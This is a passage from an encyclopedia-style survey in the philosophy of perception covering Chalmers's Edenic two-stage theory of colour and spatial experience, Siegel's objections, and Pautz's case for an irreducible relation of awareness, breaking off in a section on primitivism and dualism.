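Rosenthal has resisted being called a representationalist. Berger and Brown, in *Rosenthal's Representationalism*, argue that the label fits as long as perceptual states can represent in a different way from thoughts. They also note that his theory of qualities does not explain consciousness, since a state can have a place in the quality space without being conscious. On Rosenthal's view, a state becomes conscious when its subject has a suitable thought about being in it, and what the experience is like depends on how that thought represents the state. Berger's version leaves open which role condition to add.

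Shoemaker denies that the character of an experience could consist entirely in its similarities to and differences from other experiences. He accepts that, given what all of someone's other colour experiences are like, an experience's similarities to them settle what it is like. But he denies that the pattern of similarities alone could settle what the whole set is like. He imagines creatures whose colour space is perfectly symmetrical, so that their experiences of ripe and unripe tomatoes occupy equivalent places in it. We could discover the symmetry by testing what they can tell apart, and they would easily tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones. Yet a description that mentioned only similarities and differences would fit both experiences equally well.

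Some philosophers reply that a symmetrical quality space is impossible, because nothing would make the two experiences different. Berger notes that every quality space mapped so far is asymmetrical, so the theory avoids this problem in the known cases. But that doesn't explain why the imagined creatures could not exist, and if they could, their experiences would differ in a way that position alone does not capture.

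## Chalmers's Edenic content and the two-stage view

Representationalists want the content of an experience to explain what the experience is like and also to determine whether it is accurate. It is hard to find one property that does both. Tomatoes have reflectances, but the redness we experience does not seem like a reflectance. Experience seems to present a simple redness, which probably nothing has. In 2006 David Chalmers proposed that a colour experience has more than one content, so that no single property has to do both.

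Chalmers introduces the proposal in *Perception and the Fall from Eden* with a story. In the Garden of Eden, apples were perfectly red and people were in direct contact with their redness. Then people ate from the Tree of Illusion and the Tree of Science, and lost their reasons for believing they lived in such a world. Our experience still presents the world as if it were Eden.

### Is there one property that every red experience attributes?

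Chalmers wants to identify the phenomenal content of experience. A content C is a phenomenal content of an experience E if and only if, necessarily, every experience with the same phenomenal character as E has C. When you see a red book, "this copy is red" is not a phenomenal content of your experience, because another copy, or a hallucinated one, could look exactly the same. "There is something red at that distance and in that direction from me" is a better candidate.

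Both of these are Russellian contents, which means that they are made up of objects and properties. If the phenomenal content of colour experience is Russellian, then all experiences with the same colour character attribute the same property. Call an experience phenomenally red if it has the character that a certain shade of red normally gives our experiences, and veridical if things are as it represents them. Chalmers argues that phenomenally red experiences have no such property in common:

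1. People sometimes have veridical phenomenally red experiences of everyday things.
2. It is necessarily true that a phenomenally red experience is veridical if and only if the thing seen has the property that the experience attributes to it.
3. Colour experiences attribute nonrelational properties.
4. For any veridical phenomenally red experience of an ordinary object, there could be a nonveridical phenomenally red experience of an object with the same nonrelational properties.
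5. So there is no property that all possible phenomenally red experiences attribute.

Suppose they all attributed one property, F. An apple that you see veridically as red would have F. An object that someone else sees nonveridically as red would lack F. But F is nonrelational, and the two objects could share all their nonrelational properties, so this is impossible.

The fourth premise needs the most defence. Chalmers imagines a community with different eyes or surroundings, where apples like yours normally look green and quite different things look red. One day, strange lighting makes one of these apples look red to someone there. That person seems to be misperceiving the apple, even though it is just like yours.

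Each rival theory rejects one of the premises. Philosophers who think that nothing has the simple colours we experience deny that any of these experiences is veridical. Those who identify colours with powers to affect perceivers deny that the properties are nonrelational. Tracking theorists must reject the fourth premise. On their view, if a brain state in the other community tracks the reflectance of apples, then people in that state see apples as you do, and anyone who has a phenomenally red experience of an apple is right about it. McGinn can also reject the fourth premise, because he thinks that apples have the simple redness they appear to have.

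Chalmers supports the premise mainly by intuition. Pautz's argument about Maxwell and Twin Maxwell gives it some empirical support, since it suggests that two species could track the same reflectance and still see different colours. The argument doesn't show that the person who sees the apple as red in strange lighting is wrong, but it is natural to say so once we accept that apples normally look green in that community.

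In a stronger version of the argument, both communities look at the same apple. If one phenomenally red experience of it is veridical and another is not, the two experiences cannot attribute the same property, even a relational one, because the apple cannot have a property and lack it at the same time. Someone who thinks that colours are powers could say that each experience attributes "normally causes phenomenally red experiences in ___", and that each perceiver fills the blank. Chalmers replies that an expression with a blank does not stand for a property.

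### Picking out a colour by what it causes

Experiences that represent different properties might still pick them out in the same way. The names "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both refer to Venus, but "Hesperus" picks it out as a bright object in the evening sky and "Phosphorus" as one in the morning sky. Philosophers call such ways of picking something out modes of presentation, and a content made up of them is a Fregean content, after Gottlob Frege.

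Chalmers's first answer is that the phenomenal content of a colour experience is Fregean. A phenomenally red experience attributes whatever property normally causes phenomenally red experiences in the perceiver. For you, that property is presumably the reflectance of ripe tomatoes or its physical basis. For members of the other community, it is some other reflectance. Your experiences and theirs therefore have the same Fregean content but different Russellian contents.

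On this view, the power to affect us only determines which physical property the experience attributes, much as being visible in the evening determines which planet "Hesperus" names. The view therefore differs from the theory that colours are powers to affect us, and it allows that an apple could have been just as it looks even if there had never been any perceivers.

Chalmers considers three complaints about this answer:

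- **Relationality.** Jack and Jill have exactly the same kind of greenish experience, but different physical properties normally cause it in each of them. There seems to be one quality that things look to have to both Jack and Jill. The Fregean theory gives them only the same way of picking out two different properties.
- **Simplicity.** When you look at a lawn, nothing about normal causes or about your own experiences seems to be part of how it looks.
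- **Internal unity.** A table can look flat and feel flat, and it seems clear from the experiences themselves that this is the same property. If sight represents the normal cause of certain visual experiences and touch the normal cause of certain tactile ones, it is a lucky fact about the world that the causes coincide.

Chalmers does not think these complaints refute the Fregean answer. He thinks it gives the right results about which experiences are veridical but leaves out something about how things look.

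### An apple with every colour

To find what is missing, Chalmers asks what the world would have to be like for things to be exactly as they look. An apple would have to have a simple quality, perfect redness, spread over its surface, and we seem to grasp the whole nature of this quality just by seeing it. Some perfect colours may have parts, as perfect orange might consist of perfect redness and perfect yellowness, but Chalmers thinks the basic ones are irreducible. He is inclined to think there could have been a world with perfect colours, because the idea seems coherent.

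Chalmers gives three reasons for doubting that our world contains perfect colors. The weakest is that things can look red without being perfectly red, which makes us wonder whether anything ever is. But occasional illusions don't show that we are always mistaken. A better reason is that science explains how we see an apple by its microphysical properties, the light it reflects, and our eyes and brains, without appealing to perfect redness.

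Chalmers relies most on a case in which the same apple normally looks red to people in one community and green to people in another. If experience attributes perfect colours, there are three possibilities.

If both communities were right, the apple would be both perfectly red and perfectly green. But it could normally look blue, yellow or any other colour to other communities, and they would have just as good a claim to be right. The apple would then have every perfect colour, and by the same reasoning so would every other object. Nobody could ever be wrong about the colour of anything.

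The eyes and brains of both communities work normally, and nothing else seems to favour either as the only one that is right. If only some communities were right, we would also have little reason to think that ours is among them. Natural selection might favour creatures that can find apples, but whether apples looked red, green or blue to them would not matter to their survival.

The remaining possibility is that neither community is right, because the apple has no perfect colour. Chalmers accepts this.

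McGinn counts only actual perceivers, so he can hold that an object has two colours without concluding that it has every colour. But someone who believes in simple colours and rejects McGinn's principle connecting colours with normal appearances still has to explain what makes one community of perceivers right.

If nothing has a perfect colour, every colour experience is an illusion. Chalmers thinks this can't be the whole truth, because seeing a red wall as red is obviously different from seeing a white wall as red when someone has secretly lit it with a red lamp.

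### Two standards for one wall

Chalmers explains this difference with two standards of veridicality. A phenomenally red experience is perfectly veridical if and only if its object has perfect redness, and imperfectly veridical if and only if its object has a property that matches perfect redness. Roughly, a property matches perfect redness if it plays the role that perfect redness plays in Eden, where it normally causes phenomenally red experiences. In our world, a physical property plays this role. Chalmers thinks that imperfect veridicality is what people ordinarily mean when they call an experience veridical.

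| What the viewer sees | Quality the experience presents | Perfectly veridical? | Does the wall have the matching reflectance? | Ordinarily veridical? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A white wall in white light | Perfect whiteness | No | Yes | Yes |
| A white wall in red light that the viewer does not know about | Perfect redness | No | No, it has the one that matches perfect whiteness | No |
| A red wall in white light | Perfect redness | No | Yes | Yes |

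The view has two stages because the ordinary content depends on the Edenic content. The experience first presents a perfect colour, which determines what property an object must have for the experience to be accurate by ordinary standards. This condition is the same as in the original Fregean answer, since the property that matches perfect redness is the one that normally causes phenomenally red experiences. But the Edenic content connects this complicated condition with an experience that seems simple.

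Edenic content also resolves the three complaints. Jack's and Jill's experiences both present perfect greenness. The content is as simple as the quality seems to be. And if sight and touch both present perfect flatness, whatever property matches it is the same for both senses.

Chalmers thinks the English word "red" refers to the matching physical property, so tomatoes are red, although not perfectly red. His view of what colours are is therefore close to Byrne and Hilbert's, and he disagrees with them mainly about the content of experience.

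The two stages help with several cases that troubled tracking theorists. Different properties can match the same perfect colour for different perceivers, so John can be right by ordinary standards that a chip is pure blue while Jane is right that it is slightly greenish. For the child whose parents' species evolved under different skies, there may be no fact about which reflectance would make her hallucination accurate. This affects only the ordinary content, so what she experiences can still be definitely bluish. Perfect colours can also resemble one another just as they appear to, whatever the reflectances are like.

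These advantages depend on the first stage, which tracking no longer explains. Chalmers doesn't try to explain how a brain state comes to present perfect blueness rather than perfect yellowness, though he suspects the answer lies in the nature of consciousness.

### Shadows on a white floor

If you can see that a white wall is lit by a red lamp, it may still look white. This is an example of colour constancy, the tendency of things to seem to keep their colour when the lighting changes. Chalmers discusses a simpler case, a white floor with a sharp shadow across part of it. You judge that the whole floor is white, but the part in shadow looks different from the rest.

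On what Chalmers calls the simple view, constancy is only a matter of judgment. The shadowed part of a white floor looks just as a grey floor would in full light, and the experience presents perfect greyness. White surfaces in shadow and grey surfaces in full light both normally cause such experiences, so it is hard to say which property matches perfect greyness. Chalmers suggests that it might be a broad property that white and grey surfaces share. By ordinary standards, a white floor could then veridically look white in one light and grey in another, even though perfect whiteness and perfect greyness exclude each other.

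Chalmers leans towards the complex view, on which constancy is part of how the floor looks. The experience presents the dark part as perfectly white with a perfect shadow on it. A reflectance matches the whiteness. The shadow is harder to match, because it looks like a feature of the floor itself, but the only thing that could match it is a relation between the floor and whatever is blocking the light. Chalmers thinks this may be a good enough match. The same treatment works for the wall when its red lighting is visible. The experience would present perfect whiteness and a perfect reddish illumination, and it would be ordinarily veridical in both respects, because the wall has a white reflectance and red light is falling on it.

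In *Attenuated Representationalism*, Mendelovici (2022) thinks that this does not fully capture how shaded surfaces look. The shaded part of a white wall also looks, in a sense, the same as an unshaded grey wall. Chalmers suggests that the two may share a "superficial" colour, which follows from their real colours and the shadows on them. Mendelovici replies that the greyness does not seem to be made up of whiteness and shadow. She thinks it is more basic, and that the visual system usually represents such appearances before it works out an object's stable colour.

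If she is right, for things to be exactly as they look, the wall would have to be white all over and also grey in places. In another of Mendelovici's examples, if you hold up a finger and look at something far away, the finger seems to be in two places and also in neither. Eden would then be a bizarre and inconsistent world, and we would be astonished to discover that we lived in it.

Representationalists can accept inconsistent contents, as they already do for the waterfall illusion. But an inconsistent content makes it harder to use Eden as a standard. If a property matches a perfect one by playing the role that the perfect one plays in Eden, we need to know what happens in Eden. Chalmers could limit the comparison to single qualities such as redness, for which the story of Eden seems consistent.

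### What counts as a match

So far, a match has been whatever normally causes the right experience, but Chalmers regards this as only a first approximation. He thinks the whole range of physical colours matches the whole range of perfect ones. Colour experiences vary in three dimensions, and the matching properties are those that form a corresponding three-dimensional range and normally cause the experiences. This allows for exceptions, such as Saul Kripke's example of a shade of yellow that kills anyone who looks at it. That shade never causes an experience, but it can still match a perfect yellow because of its place among the other colours.

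Dalbey and Saad also match whole ranges, but on their view the match determines which quality a brain state presents. For Chalmers, the match determines only what would make the experience ordinarily veridical, so an unclear match does not make it unclear how things look.

Chalmers doubts that anyone can define matching exactly. He instead describes it as the relation M such that, necessarily, an experience is ordinarily veridical if and only if its object has properties that bear M to the perfect ones. This is not circular, because we can already tell in many cases whether an experience is veridical. But our judgments about veridicality then cannot test the second stage, since we would adjust our account of M to fit them.

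Nothing in the way an apple looks seems to correspond to matching. Chalmers thinks the matching condition comes from the experience's inferential role, that is, from what a rational person would conclude on learning more. Suppose something looks red to a woman, and she then learns that its surface usually looks green and looked red only because of odd lighting. She should conclude that it was not as it looked. If she learns instead that its surface is the kind that usually looks red, she should conclude that it was as it looked.

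It is less clear whether everyone has to reason this way, and Chalmers leaves the question open. A stricter person might learn that nothing is perfectly red and reject all colour experience as mistaken. If that response is just as rational, then the phenomenal character of an experience determines that its object must match a perfect colour, but not how good the match must be.

### Pain in an ankle

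Pain shows that normal causation is not always enough for a match. When your ankle hurts, a painful quality seems to be in the ankle, so there should be a property of perfect pain. But it seems impossible for an ankle to be in perfect pain if nobody feels it, whereas an apple could be perfectly red in a world without perceivers. Perfect pain would have to be a feature of the ankle itself and also guarantee that an experience exists somewhere else. Chalmers thinks that no property could do both, and that we can know this by reasoning alone.

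On the simple account, tissue damage should match perfect pain because it normally causes pain. People whose ankles hurt without any damage would then be having an illusion, but we rarely say that about an intense pain. Chalmers suggests that tissue damage doesn't match perfect pain because it has no necessary connection with feeling, and that the property of causing a painful experience doesn't match because it is not a feature of the ankle in itself. The Edenic standard may be too high to be worth applying to the world.

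Smells are similar, since people seldom call a smell illusory even when something unusual causes it. Chalmers is unsure whether this is because smells seem less like features of the world or because we rely on them less for information. The causal part of matching gives clear results for colour but not for every sense. What else a match requires seems to depend on how we happen to talk about each sense.

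### Could perfect redness be a reflectance?

A physicalist might accept everything Chalmers says about how redness seems and still identify perfect redness with a physical property, a reflectance, of which we have a simple concept. Chalmers considers this view coherent and thinks Byrne and Hilbert may hold something close to it. It would make many of our colour experiences perfectly veridical, so we would not need a second standard of veridicality.

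Chalmers rejects identifying perfect colours with physical properties such as reflectance because of the two communities. If perfect redness is the apple's reflectance, then either people who see the apple as green are wrong for no good reason, or they could not really be seeing it as green. He also thinks we can conceive of a world with the same physical properties but no perfect colours. The second argument will not persuade a physicalist who denies that what we can conceive is a guide to what is possible. The first is more serious, because tracking theorists already face the same problem with Maxwell and Twin Maxwell. Chalmers also considers identifying perfect colours with properties of something mental, such as the visual field. He thinks this is hard to extend to other qualities, because nothing in the mind seems to have the height that we see a tree as having.

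### Do we believe what we see?

Susanna Siegel (2013) doubts that the two contents fit together as Chalmers says, and raises two main objections in *Are There Edenic Grounds of Perceptual Intentionality?*

The first is about how well experience reveals the perfect qualities. Chalmers seems to think that if we experience the same perfect property twice, careful reflection should tell us that it is the same one. Siegel imagines a cyclist in Eden who feels the slope of a road through the resistance of the pedals. On a flat stretch, she rightly judges from the resistance that the road is flat. A little later, still on the flat, her legs are tired and she feels slightly more resistance. Siegel argues that this could also be an experience of flatness, because flatness does not have to feel one particular way. But if the cyclist is a novice, she might reasonably wonder whether the road has begun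 to rise. She would then have experienced flatness twice without being able to tell that it was the same property. The road might also look flat to her at that moment, which casts doubt on the idea that sight and touch reveal by themselves that they present the same property.

Chalmers could say that the two experiences present the same flatness but different degrees of resistance, much as he separates a floor's whiteness from the shadow on it. Siegel thinks the two can't be separated here, because feeling the resistance is part of feeling the slope. The case seems to count against the claim that experience fully reveals perfect properties. It is less clear that it counts against the two-stage view, since an experience could present perfect flatness without making it easy to recognise.

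Her other objection concerns belief. On Chalmers's view, a pomegranate most directly appears to be perfectly red, but we normally come to believe, apparently, only that it has the matching property. So whenever we form an ordinary belief about colour, we disregard how things most immediately seem. Siegel finds this psychologically implausible, because appearances are hard to ignore. If someone praises a cousin in a disdainful voice, it is difficult to attend only to the words. People with schizophrenia who know that the voices they hear are not real report that the voices are much easier to ignore when medication makes them quieter.

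Siegel also argues that if you learn that your experience of the pomegranate is veridical by ordinary standards, it should be rational to believe that the pomegranate has the properties it most directly appears to have. Chalmers has to deny this, so on his view the way things look seems to play no direct part in justifying our beliefs about them.

Chalmers's account of inferential role suggests an answer. Someone who sees the pomegranate can judge that it is red without having any view about the nature of redness. She takes the pomegranate to have the quality she sees, and leaves open what that quality will turn out to be. She can therefore keep her belief when she learns about reflectances, even though the belief took account of how the fruit looked. This plausibly describes someone who has studied the science of colour, but it is less convincing for a child, who may well believe that the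 pomegranate has exactly the quality it appears to have. Chalmers could accept that many people believe this and are wrong, but he would then be holding their beliefs to a stricter standard than the ordinary one by which their experiences count as veridical.

### Left, large and square

In 2006 Chalmers extended the two stages to space. We can imagine a world in which everything, including the people, is stretched in one direction but otherwise behaves as things do here. What looks square to its inhabitants would be a long rectangle by our measurements, but they do not seem to be under an illusion. Chalmers concluded that their experiences and ours both present perfect squareness, and that a different physical shape matches it in each world.

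Chalmers's later work gives the causal part of the view a larger role. In *Three Puzzles About Spatial Experience*, he asks whether someone could be wrong all their life about which side things are on, how big they are, or what shape they are. He argues that such illusions are impossible, because "left", "one metre" and "square" refer to whatever normally causes the corresponding experiences in us. He calls this view spatial functionalism.

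The three cases differ in what remains for the first stage to do. Most philosophers of physics think there is no intrinsic difference between left and right, and that a mirror image of the universe would just be the same universe described differently. Chalmers tentatively thinks the same is true of experience. If someone had a mirror-reversed field of view, and all their memories and habits were reversed too, their experience might be exactly like yours. There would then be no perfect leftness for experience to present. He also doubts that we experience absolute size, since people on a planet where everything was twice as big would presumably see their surroundings just as we see ours. But looking square seems intrinsically different from looking oblong, as looking red does from looking green, so he keeps perfect squareness.

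To show that nothing is perfectly square, he uses special relativity. An object that moves past us at speed *v* is shorter in its direction of motion by the factor

√(1 − v²/c²),

where *c* is the speed of light. At 0.87 times the speed of light, this is about 0.49. Suppose that a duplicate of the Earth passes us at that speed, and that Albert and his duplicate each look at something that appears square. By our measurements, the duplicate's object is only half as long in one direction as in the other. But by the duplicate's measurements, Albert's object is the squashed one. According to relativity, neither set of measurements is the correct one, so it would be arbitrary to say that only one of the two men is seeing things as they are.

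One could reply that both objects are square when measured by someone moving along with them, and that this is the property both experiences attribute. Chalmers answers that "square" does not ordinarily mean this, since we say that a square stops being square when it speeds up. His point is fair about the word but seems less decisive about the experience, which might attribute a property with no everyday name. *Spatial Experience and Special Relativity* (2017) also defends the view that things in our world do have Edenic shapes.

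If nothing has perfect shape properties, shape is in the same position as colour. This bears on a puzzle that Pautz (2018) raises for internalists in *How Can Brains in Vats Experience a Spatial World?* If a brain that has always floated in empty space could have all your experiences, it would experience shapes and could acquire concepts of them, despite having no contact with anything that has those shapes. On Chalmers's view, you have never had contact with a perfectly square thing either. The brain's isolation therefore creates no special difficulty about perfect squareness, but we still need to know what relates any brain to that property.

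## Pautz's irreducible relation of awareness and the consciousness-first account of thought

Chalmers does not explain the relation between a brain and perfect redness or perfect squareness. Pautz claims in *A Simple View of Consciousness* (2010) that nobody could explain this relation by identifying it with something physical.

Chalmers argues for a similar view from how colours seem and what we can conceive, whereas Pautz combines a claim about the structure of experience with findings about the brain.

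### A relation that reaches outwards but depends on the brain

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Having a colour, taste or pain experience consists in bearing the representation relation to properties that do not belong to the experience or the brain.
2. Two people whose senses track the same properties could bear this relation to different properties, because their brains and behaviour differ.
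3. So the relation is not a form of tracking.
4. Any other physical relation that differed between these two people would have to depend on their internal states or on what those states do, and no such relation fits what we know about the representation relation.
5. So the representation relation is not a physical relation.

Pautz supports the first premise partly by pointing out that even a hallucination can enable someone to think about shapes. Exceptions such as blurry vision or moods would not matter, since the argument needs the premise to hold only for experiences of colour, taste and pain. Papineau rejects the premise. If experiences are just neural states, people with different neural states can have different experiences, and there is no puzzle about how they come to be related to different external properties. The argument therefore works only against reductionists who are also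 representationalists.

The neural evidence and the twin cases support the second premise, internal dependence. The argument requires this premise to hold for only one possible pair of perceivers.

Most of the work is in the fourth step. There is nothing incoherent about a relation that reaches outside a thing but depends on what is inside it. An object's mass in grams relates it to a number, and although the number is not in the object, the object's own mass determines which number it is. A reductionist might hope for a similar rule that leads from brain states to sensible properties. But each sense might need its own rule, and there could be senses unlike any of ours. Without a general rule, the reductionist would have to define the relation by an endless list:

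x is in brain state b₁ and y = s₁, or x is in b₂ and y = s₂, or …

Here each s is an array of sensible properties. Many such lists agree about every creature we have talked about but disagree about Blurg, an imaginary creature. Nothing in our use of the words "conscious of" favours one list over the others, and the lists are all equally unnatural. Yet we do refer to one relation, and there seems to be a fact about what Blurg experiences.

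A single rule for every possible sense would avoid this objection. In 2010 Pautz doubted that such rules exist even for our own senses, partly because the spatial maps in the human brain are too rough to yield everything we see. By 2017 he expected researchers to find regular connections between neural patterns and the qualities we experience. The more regular those connections are, the easier it is for a reductionist to claim that they define the relation of awareness. Pautz would have to reply that two things can be connected by a law without being identical.

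Relations based on behaviour have other problems. If a bird takes two bites of a poisonous frog and gets more of the toxin in the second, the second probably tastes worse. But on a theory that bases content on use, both experiences seem to represent the same thing, that the frog is poisonous.

Another proposal, which draws on David Lewis, is that people have the experiences that the best interpretation of their species' behaviour assigns to them. Suppose Mabel puts two objects together. She might see two reds and want to sort reds together, or see two greens and want to sort greens together, and both interpretations make sense of what she does. When we interpret beliefs, we can rule out those that would be unreasonable given the person's evidence. Pautz argues that we cannot rule out experiences this way, because it makes no sense to call an experience unreasonable given someone's evidence.

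Pautz spends only a few lines on relations that combine internal and functional factors, which he thinks inherit the problems of both. This seems too quick, since Dalbey and Saad's later structure-matching theory needs neither an endless list nor a best interpretation, though it has other problems.

Byrne and Tye reply that the right physical relation may be unknown because sensory systems are very complex and our knowledge of them has large gaps. Pautz answers that further discoveries about the brain would not help, just as nobody could learn what gives Chinese characters their meanings by studying their shapes. That is a good answer if the discoveries concern only neural detail, but it does not rule out a new idea about how brain, behaviour and surroundings together determine content.

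If the relation is primitive, it can connect us with properties outside the brain even though the brain helps to determine which ones. It is also natural enough for our words to refer to it, even if its physical basis is messy. The 2010 paper leaves open whether the subject's surroundings also help to determine these properties, but by 2017 Pautz held that a subject's neural state alone determines which qualities the subject experiences. The view still needs laws connecting neural states with qualities, and whether this makes it a form of dualism is a separate question.

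### The red rock inside the black one

Pautz's Significance Argument, published in 2017, appeals to three features of awareness. Being aware of a quality gives us reasons for belief and enables us to think about that quality in particular. It also seems unlike any relation we bear to qualities we are not aware of. Pautz argues that no form of tracking could have all three features, because every form of tracking has close relatives that are not awareness.

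On Black-and-White Earth, every object has a black, grey or white surface and a coloured object sealed inside it. The inner object is red if the surface is black, reddish orange if it is grey, and green if it is white. A very fast chemical process makes a change in either colour change the other. When Mary, who lives there, looks at a black rock, her brain state responds to the black outside and, one step further back in the causal chain, to the red inside.

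Suppose tracking theorists find an exact relation, "tracking-17", that Mary bears to black but not to red. She will also bear a relation to red, "tracking-18", that adds one causal step. If awareness is tracking-17, Mary is fully aware of black and not at all aware of red, yet her relations to the two colours are almost the same. Pautz thinks this is as absurd as saying that red is almost exactly like middle C.

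Suppose that Mary sees a black thing, a dark grey thing and a white thing. She has a reason to believe that black is more like dark grey than like white. But she also bears tracking-18 to the red, reddish orange and green inside these things. If that gives her a reason to believe that red is more like reddish orange than like green, she has reasons for beliefs about colours she has never seen. If it does not, two nearly identical relations differ completely in what they justify. This would be like saying that one degree of pain gives you a reason to want it to stop, but a barely different degree gives you none.

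Geoff Lee argues that if reductive materialism is true, states that are not experiences can matter as much as experiences, including for what it is reasonable to believe. Lee compares different subjects, such as a human and an unconscious robot. Pautz replies that the view is much harder to accept when applied to a single subject, because it implies that Mary has reasons concerning the hidden colours.

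The last part of the argument is about which quality we are aware of. A tomato reflects photons in certain proportions. It also has the more abstract property of reflecting, in those proportions, whatever particles play the role of light. Mary's brain responds to both properties. Now suppose Mary has a twin in a world where light consists of particles like those Newton believed in, and the twin sees a tomato with the same reflectance curve. The twin sees red if redness is the abstract property, but some quality we cannot imagine if redness is the disposition to reflect photons. So if there is no fact about which property Mary's experience represents, there is no fact about whether her twin's experience is like hers.

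A tracking theorist might say that Mary is aware only of the black because only the black is available to her thoughts. Pautz replies that her thoughts also respond to the red, one causal step further back, so they have a relation to the red that is very similar to the one that gives them access to the black. He credits a discussion with the philosopher Jeff Speaks for this reply.

Physicalists would do better to accept that the relations are nearly alike and explain why this sounds absurd. Mary has one experience, and the question is what it represents. A person's name refers to that person and not to their mother, even though the causal chain behind the name runs through both, and few people conclude that reference must be irreducible. Mary also cannot compare her relations to black and red by introspection, because she cannot introspect her relation to red. This considerably weakens the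 claim that the two relations must be very different.

Physicalists who give this reply must still accept that a tiny physical difference can determine whether someone has a reason for a belief. Conventions can create such cut-offs, as when one missing signature decides who owns a house, but reasons for belief do not seem to be conventional. The reply also has more trouble with Mary's twin, since a name can be somewhat indeterminate in a way that an experience apparently cannot. To avoid indeterminacy, a physicalist must identify awareness with one exact relation. Pautz adds that the words "conscious of" must then refer to that relation rather than to similar ones, which requires an equally exact account of reference.

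Pautz's own view also requires unexplained connections, such as whatever links Mary's neural state to one quality rather than another. He concedes that making awareness primitive allows it to be unlike every other relation but does not guarantee that it is. He says that everyone faces some version of the gap between brain and experience, and he expects that a large, still unknown physical difference separates the brain states that go with consciousness from those that do not. If researchers found only small differences, his view too would make something as momentous as consciousness depend on a slight physical difference.

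### How experience could fix belief

Pautz accepts restricted prioritism, the view that experience explains belief and desire but not its own intentionality. He also holds that the representation relation is irreducible. Together, these two claims make his view consciousness-first. He explains thought in terms of the reasons that experience provides.

Pautz adapts Lewis's idea that a person's beliefs and desires are those that make the best sense of the person. He imagines Karl, an early human without language, who sees a rock flying towards him and moves out of the way. We could interpret Karl as believing that the rock is moving away, wanting it to hit him, and believing that his movement will magically turn it round. This interpretation fits his behaviour perfectly, but it makes him needlessly irrational, because his experience gives him a reason to believe that the rock is coming towards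 him. So although interpretation could not determine what Mabel experiences, it can determine much of what Karl believes, given what he experiences.

Jerry Fodor's rival theory is that to believe something is to have an inner sentence with that meaning in the right functional role. Pautz objects that a brief neural fault could swap Karl's inner sentences without changing his experiences or behaviour. Fodor's theory implies that Karl would then believe for ten seconds that the ice cream he was happily eating tasted disgusting, and would want it for that reason. Fodor could accept this as a strange but possible malfunction, but most people would probably say that Karl still thought the ice cream tasted good.

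The theory also implies limits on thought without language. Karl can see that there are three shells on the ground. Suppose that an unconscious mechanism also makes him wave his arms whenever there are exactly 167. He might believe that there are 167 shells and want to wave at 167, or mistakenly believe that there are 168 and want to wave at 168. His experience does not favour either interpretation, so he has no definite belief about the exact number. Pautz therefore adds language, which gives the account four stages:

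1. Karl's brain determines what he experiences.
2. His experiences and his dispositions to act determine his simple beliefs and desires.
3. Those beliefs give meaning to his community's first words, and rules of use help to give meaning to later ones.
4. By understanding and accepting sentences, he comes to believe things about large numbers, democracy or neutrinos.

The account has two gaps. It assumes facts about what is reasonable to believe and want, which Pautz does not try to reduce. He also admits that he has no general definition of accepting a sentence, though such a definition must not presuppose belief if the last stage of the account is to explain belief.

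### Do thoughts have a feel of their own?

Pautz belongs to the phenomenal intentionality program, whose members give consciousness a foundational role in explaining intentionality. Many of them, including Terence Horgan and John Tienson, hold that thoughts have a phenomenal character beyond that of any images or inner speech, and that this character fixes the thoughts' content. In one of their examples, you hear "Visiting relatives can be boring" first as a remark about relatives who visit and then as a remark about going to see them. The sound may be the same both times, but the experiences seem to differ.

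They think that such experiences solve a problem from Saul Kripke's work on Wittgenstein. The problem is to explain what makes it true that you mean addition rather than a function that differs from it only for numbers too large for anyone to compute with. According to Horgan, Tienson and their colleague George Graham, the physical facts cannot determine which one you mean, so the feel of the thought must do so.

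In *Does Phenomenology Ground Mental Content?* (2013), Pautz replies that philosophers who think thoughts need a special feel overlook sensory experience. To support their view, they would have to show that people with all our sensory experiences, language and physical states, but without this feel, would have much less definite thoughts. Pautz's own answer to Kripke's problem is that addition is the simplest rule that fits how we use the plus sign.

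Pautz also objects that if thoughts were special experiences, there would have to be separate laws connecting brain states with thoughts about sums, friends and democracy. He needs such laws himself, but only for sensory qualities, so he needs far fewer. In another objection, he imagines a disembodied brain that has the supposed experience of thinking that 68 plus 57 is 125 but could never experience several things at once. Philip Goff and Uriah Kriegel accept that this is possible. Pautz thinks that such a brain would have no concept of number and so could not have the thought. Michelle Montague and Charles Siewert agree that thoughts depend on other abilities, but Pautz thinks they do not explain this dependence.

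### How could an isolated brain experience roundness?

If neural states determine experience, a brain that has always floated in empty space could experience roundness. Pautz treats this as further evidence for a primitive relation, since the brain bears no interesting physical relation to roundness. He quotes Ned Block as agreeing that internalists "should acknowledge an irreducible representation relation".

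But this does not explain why the brain state goes with roundness rather than squareness. Unlike Chalmers, Pautz allows that things may really have the shapes we see, so he has to explain why the shapes our brains present to us so often match the shapes in front of us.

Natural selection favours brain states that guide the body well, since misjudging shapes can be harmful. But if the link between a brain state and roundness is a further law, selection for good guidance doesn't by itself explain why the state that guides your hand around a ball also makes the ball look round. A tracking theorist has less to explain, because on that view responding to round things in the right way is what makes the state represent roundness.

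### Appearances that seem impossible

Pautz also raises a puzzle about what he calls the laws of appearance. It seems impossible for a surface to look pure blue and pure yellow all over at once, or for one thing to look both perfectly round and perfectly square. Yet a confused person could believe that something is both round and square. The puzzle is why experience can't represent these combinations too, if it represents the world somewhat as belief does.

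The sense-datum theory easily explains why nothing seems able to appear both round and square, since a mental image would really have to be both, which is impossible. Representationalists accept that experience represents something impossible in the waterfall illusion, so they cannot say that it never does. They have to explain why some impossible contents can appear to us and others apparently cannot.

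The opponent-process theory might explain why humans never see certain combinations of colors, since a single channel cannot signal yellow and blue at once. But the theory leaves open whether a creature with different wiring could see something as both pure blue and pure yellow. A primitivist could say that the representation relation by its nature excludes such combinations, but that restates the law without explaining it.

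Some of these laws may only reflect human limits. If some of Crane and Piantanida's observers really saw reddish green, then seeing it only seemed impossible because of how human vision normally works. It is harder to imagine an experiment that would make something look perfectly round and perfectly square at once, so shape may be the better test of whether any laws of appearance hold for every possible perceiver.

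## Whether primitivist representationalism is a form of dualism

Primitivists about the representation relation cannot define it in physical terms, so they need principles linking brain states to the qualities they make people aware of. Dualists need such principles too, so primitivism may seem to be a form of dualism. Whether it is depends on whether the principles could have been different.

### Three positions and a test

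Reductive physicalists hold that we could in principle use the terms of basic physics, and neutral notions such as space, time and logic, to define every property that anything in our world has. Pautz (2020), in *How to Achieve the Physicalist Dream*, counts most functionalists among them, since "having some property that plays a certain role" can be such a definition.

Property dualists deny that experiences have such definitions and hold that only contingent laws of nature connect experiences with brains. They need not believe in souls. Schaffer (2020), in *Naturalistic Dualism and the Problem of the Physical Correlate*, takes dualism to be the view that the physical and the mental are both fundamental.

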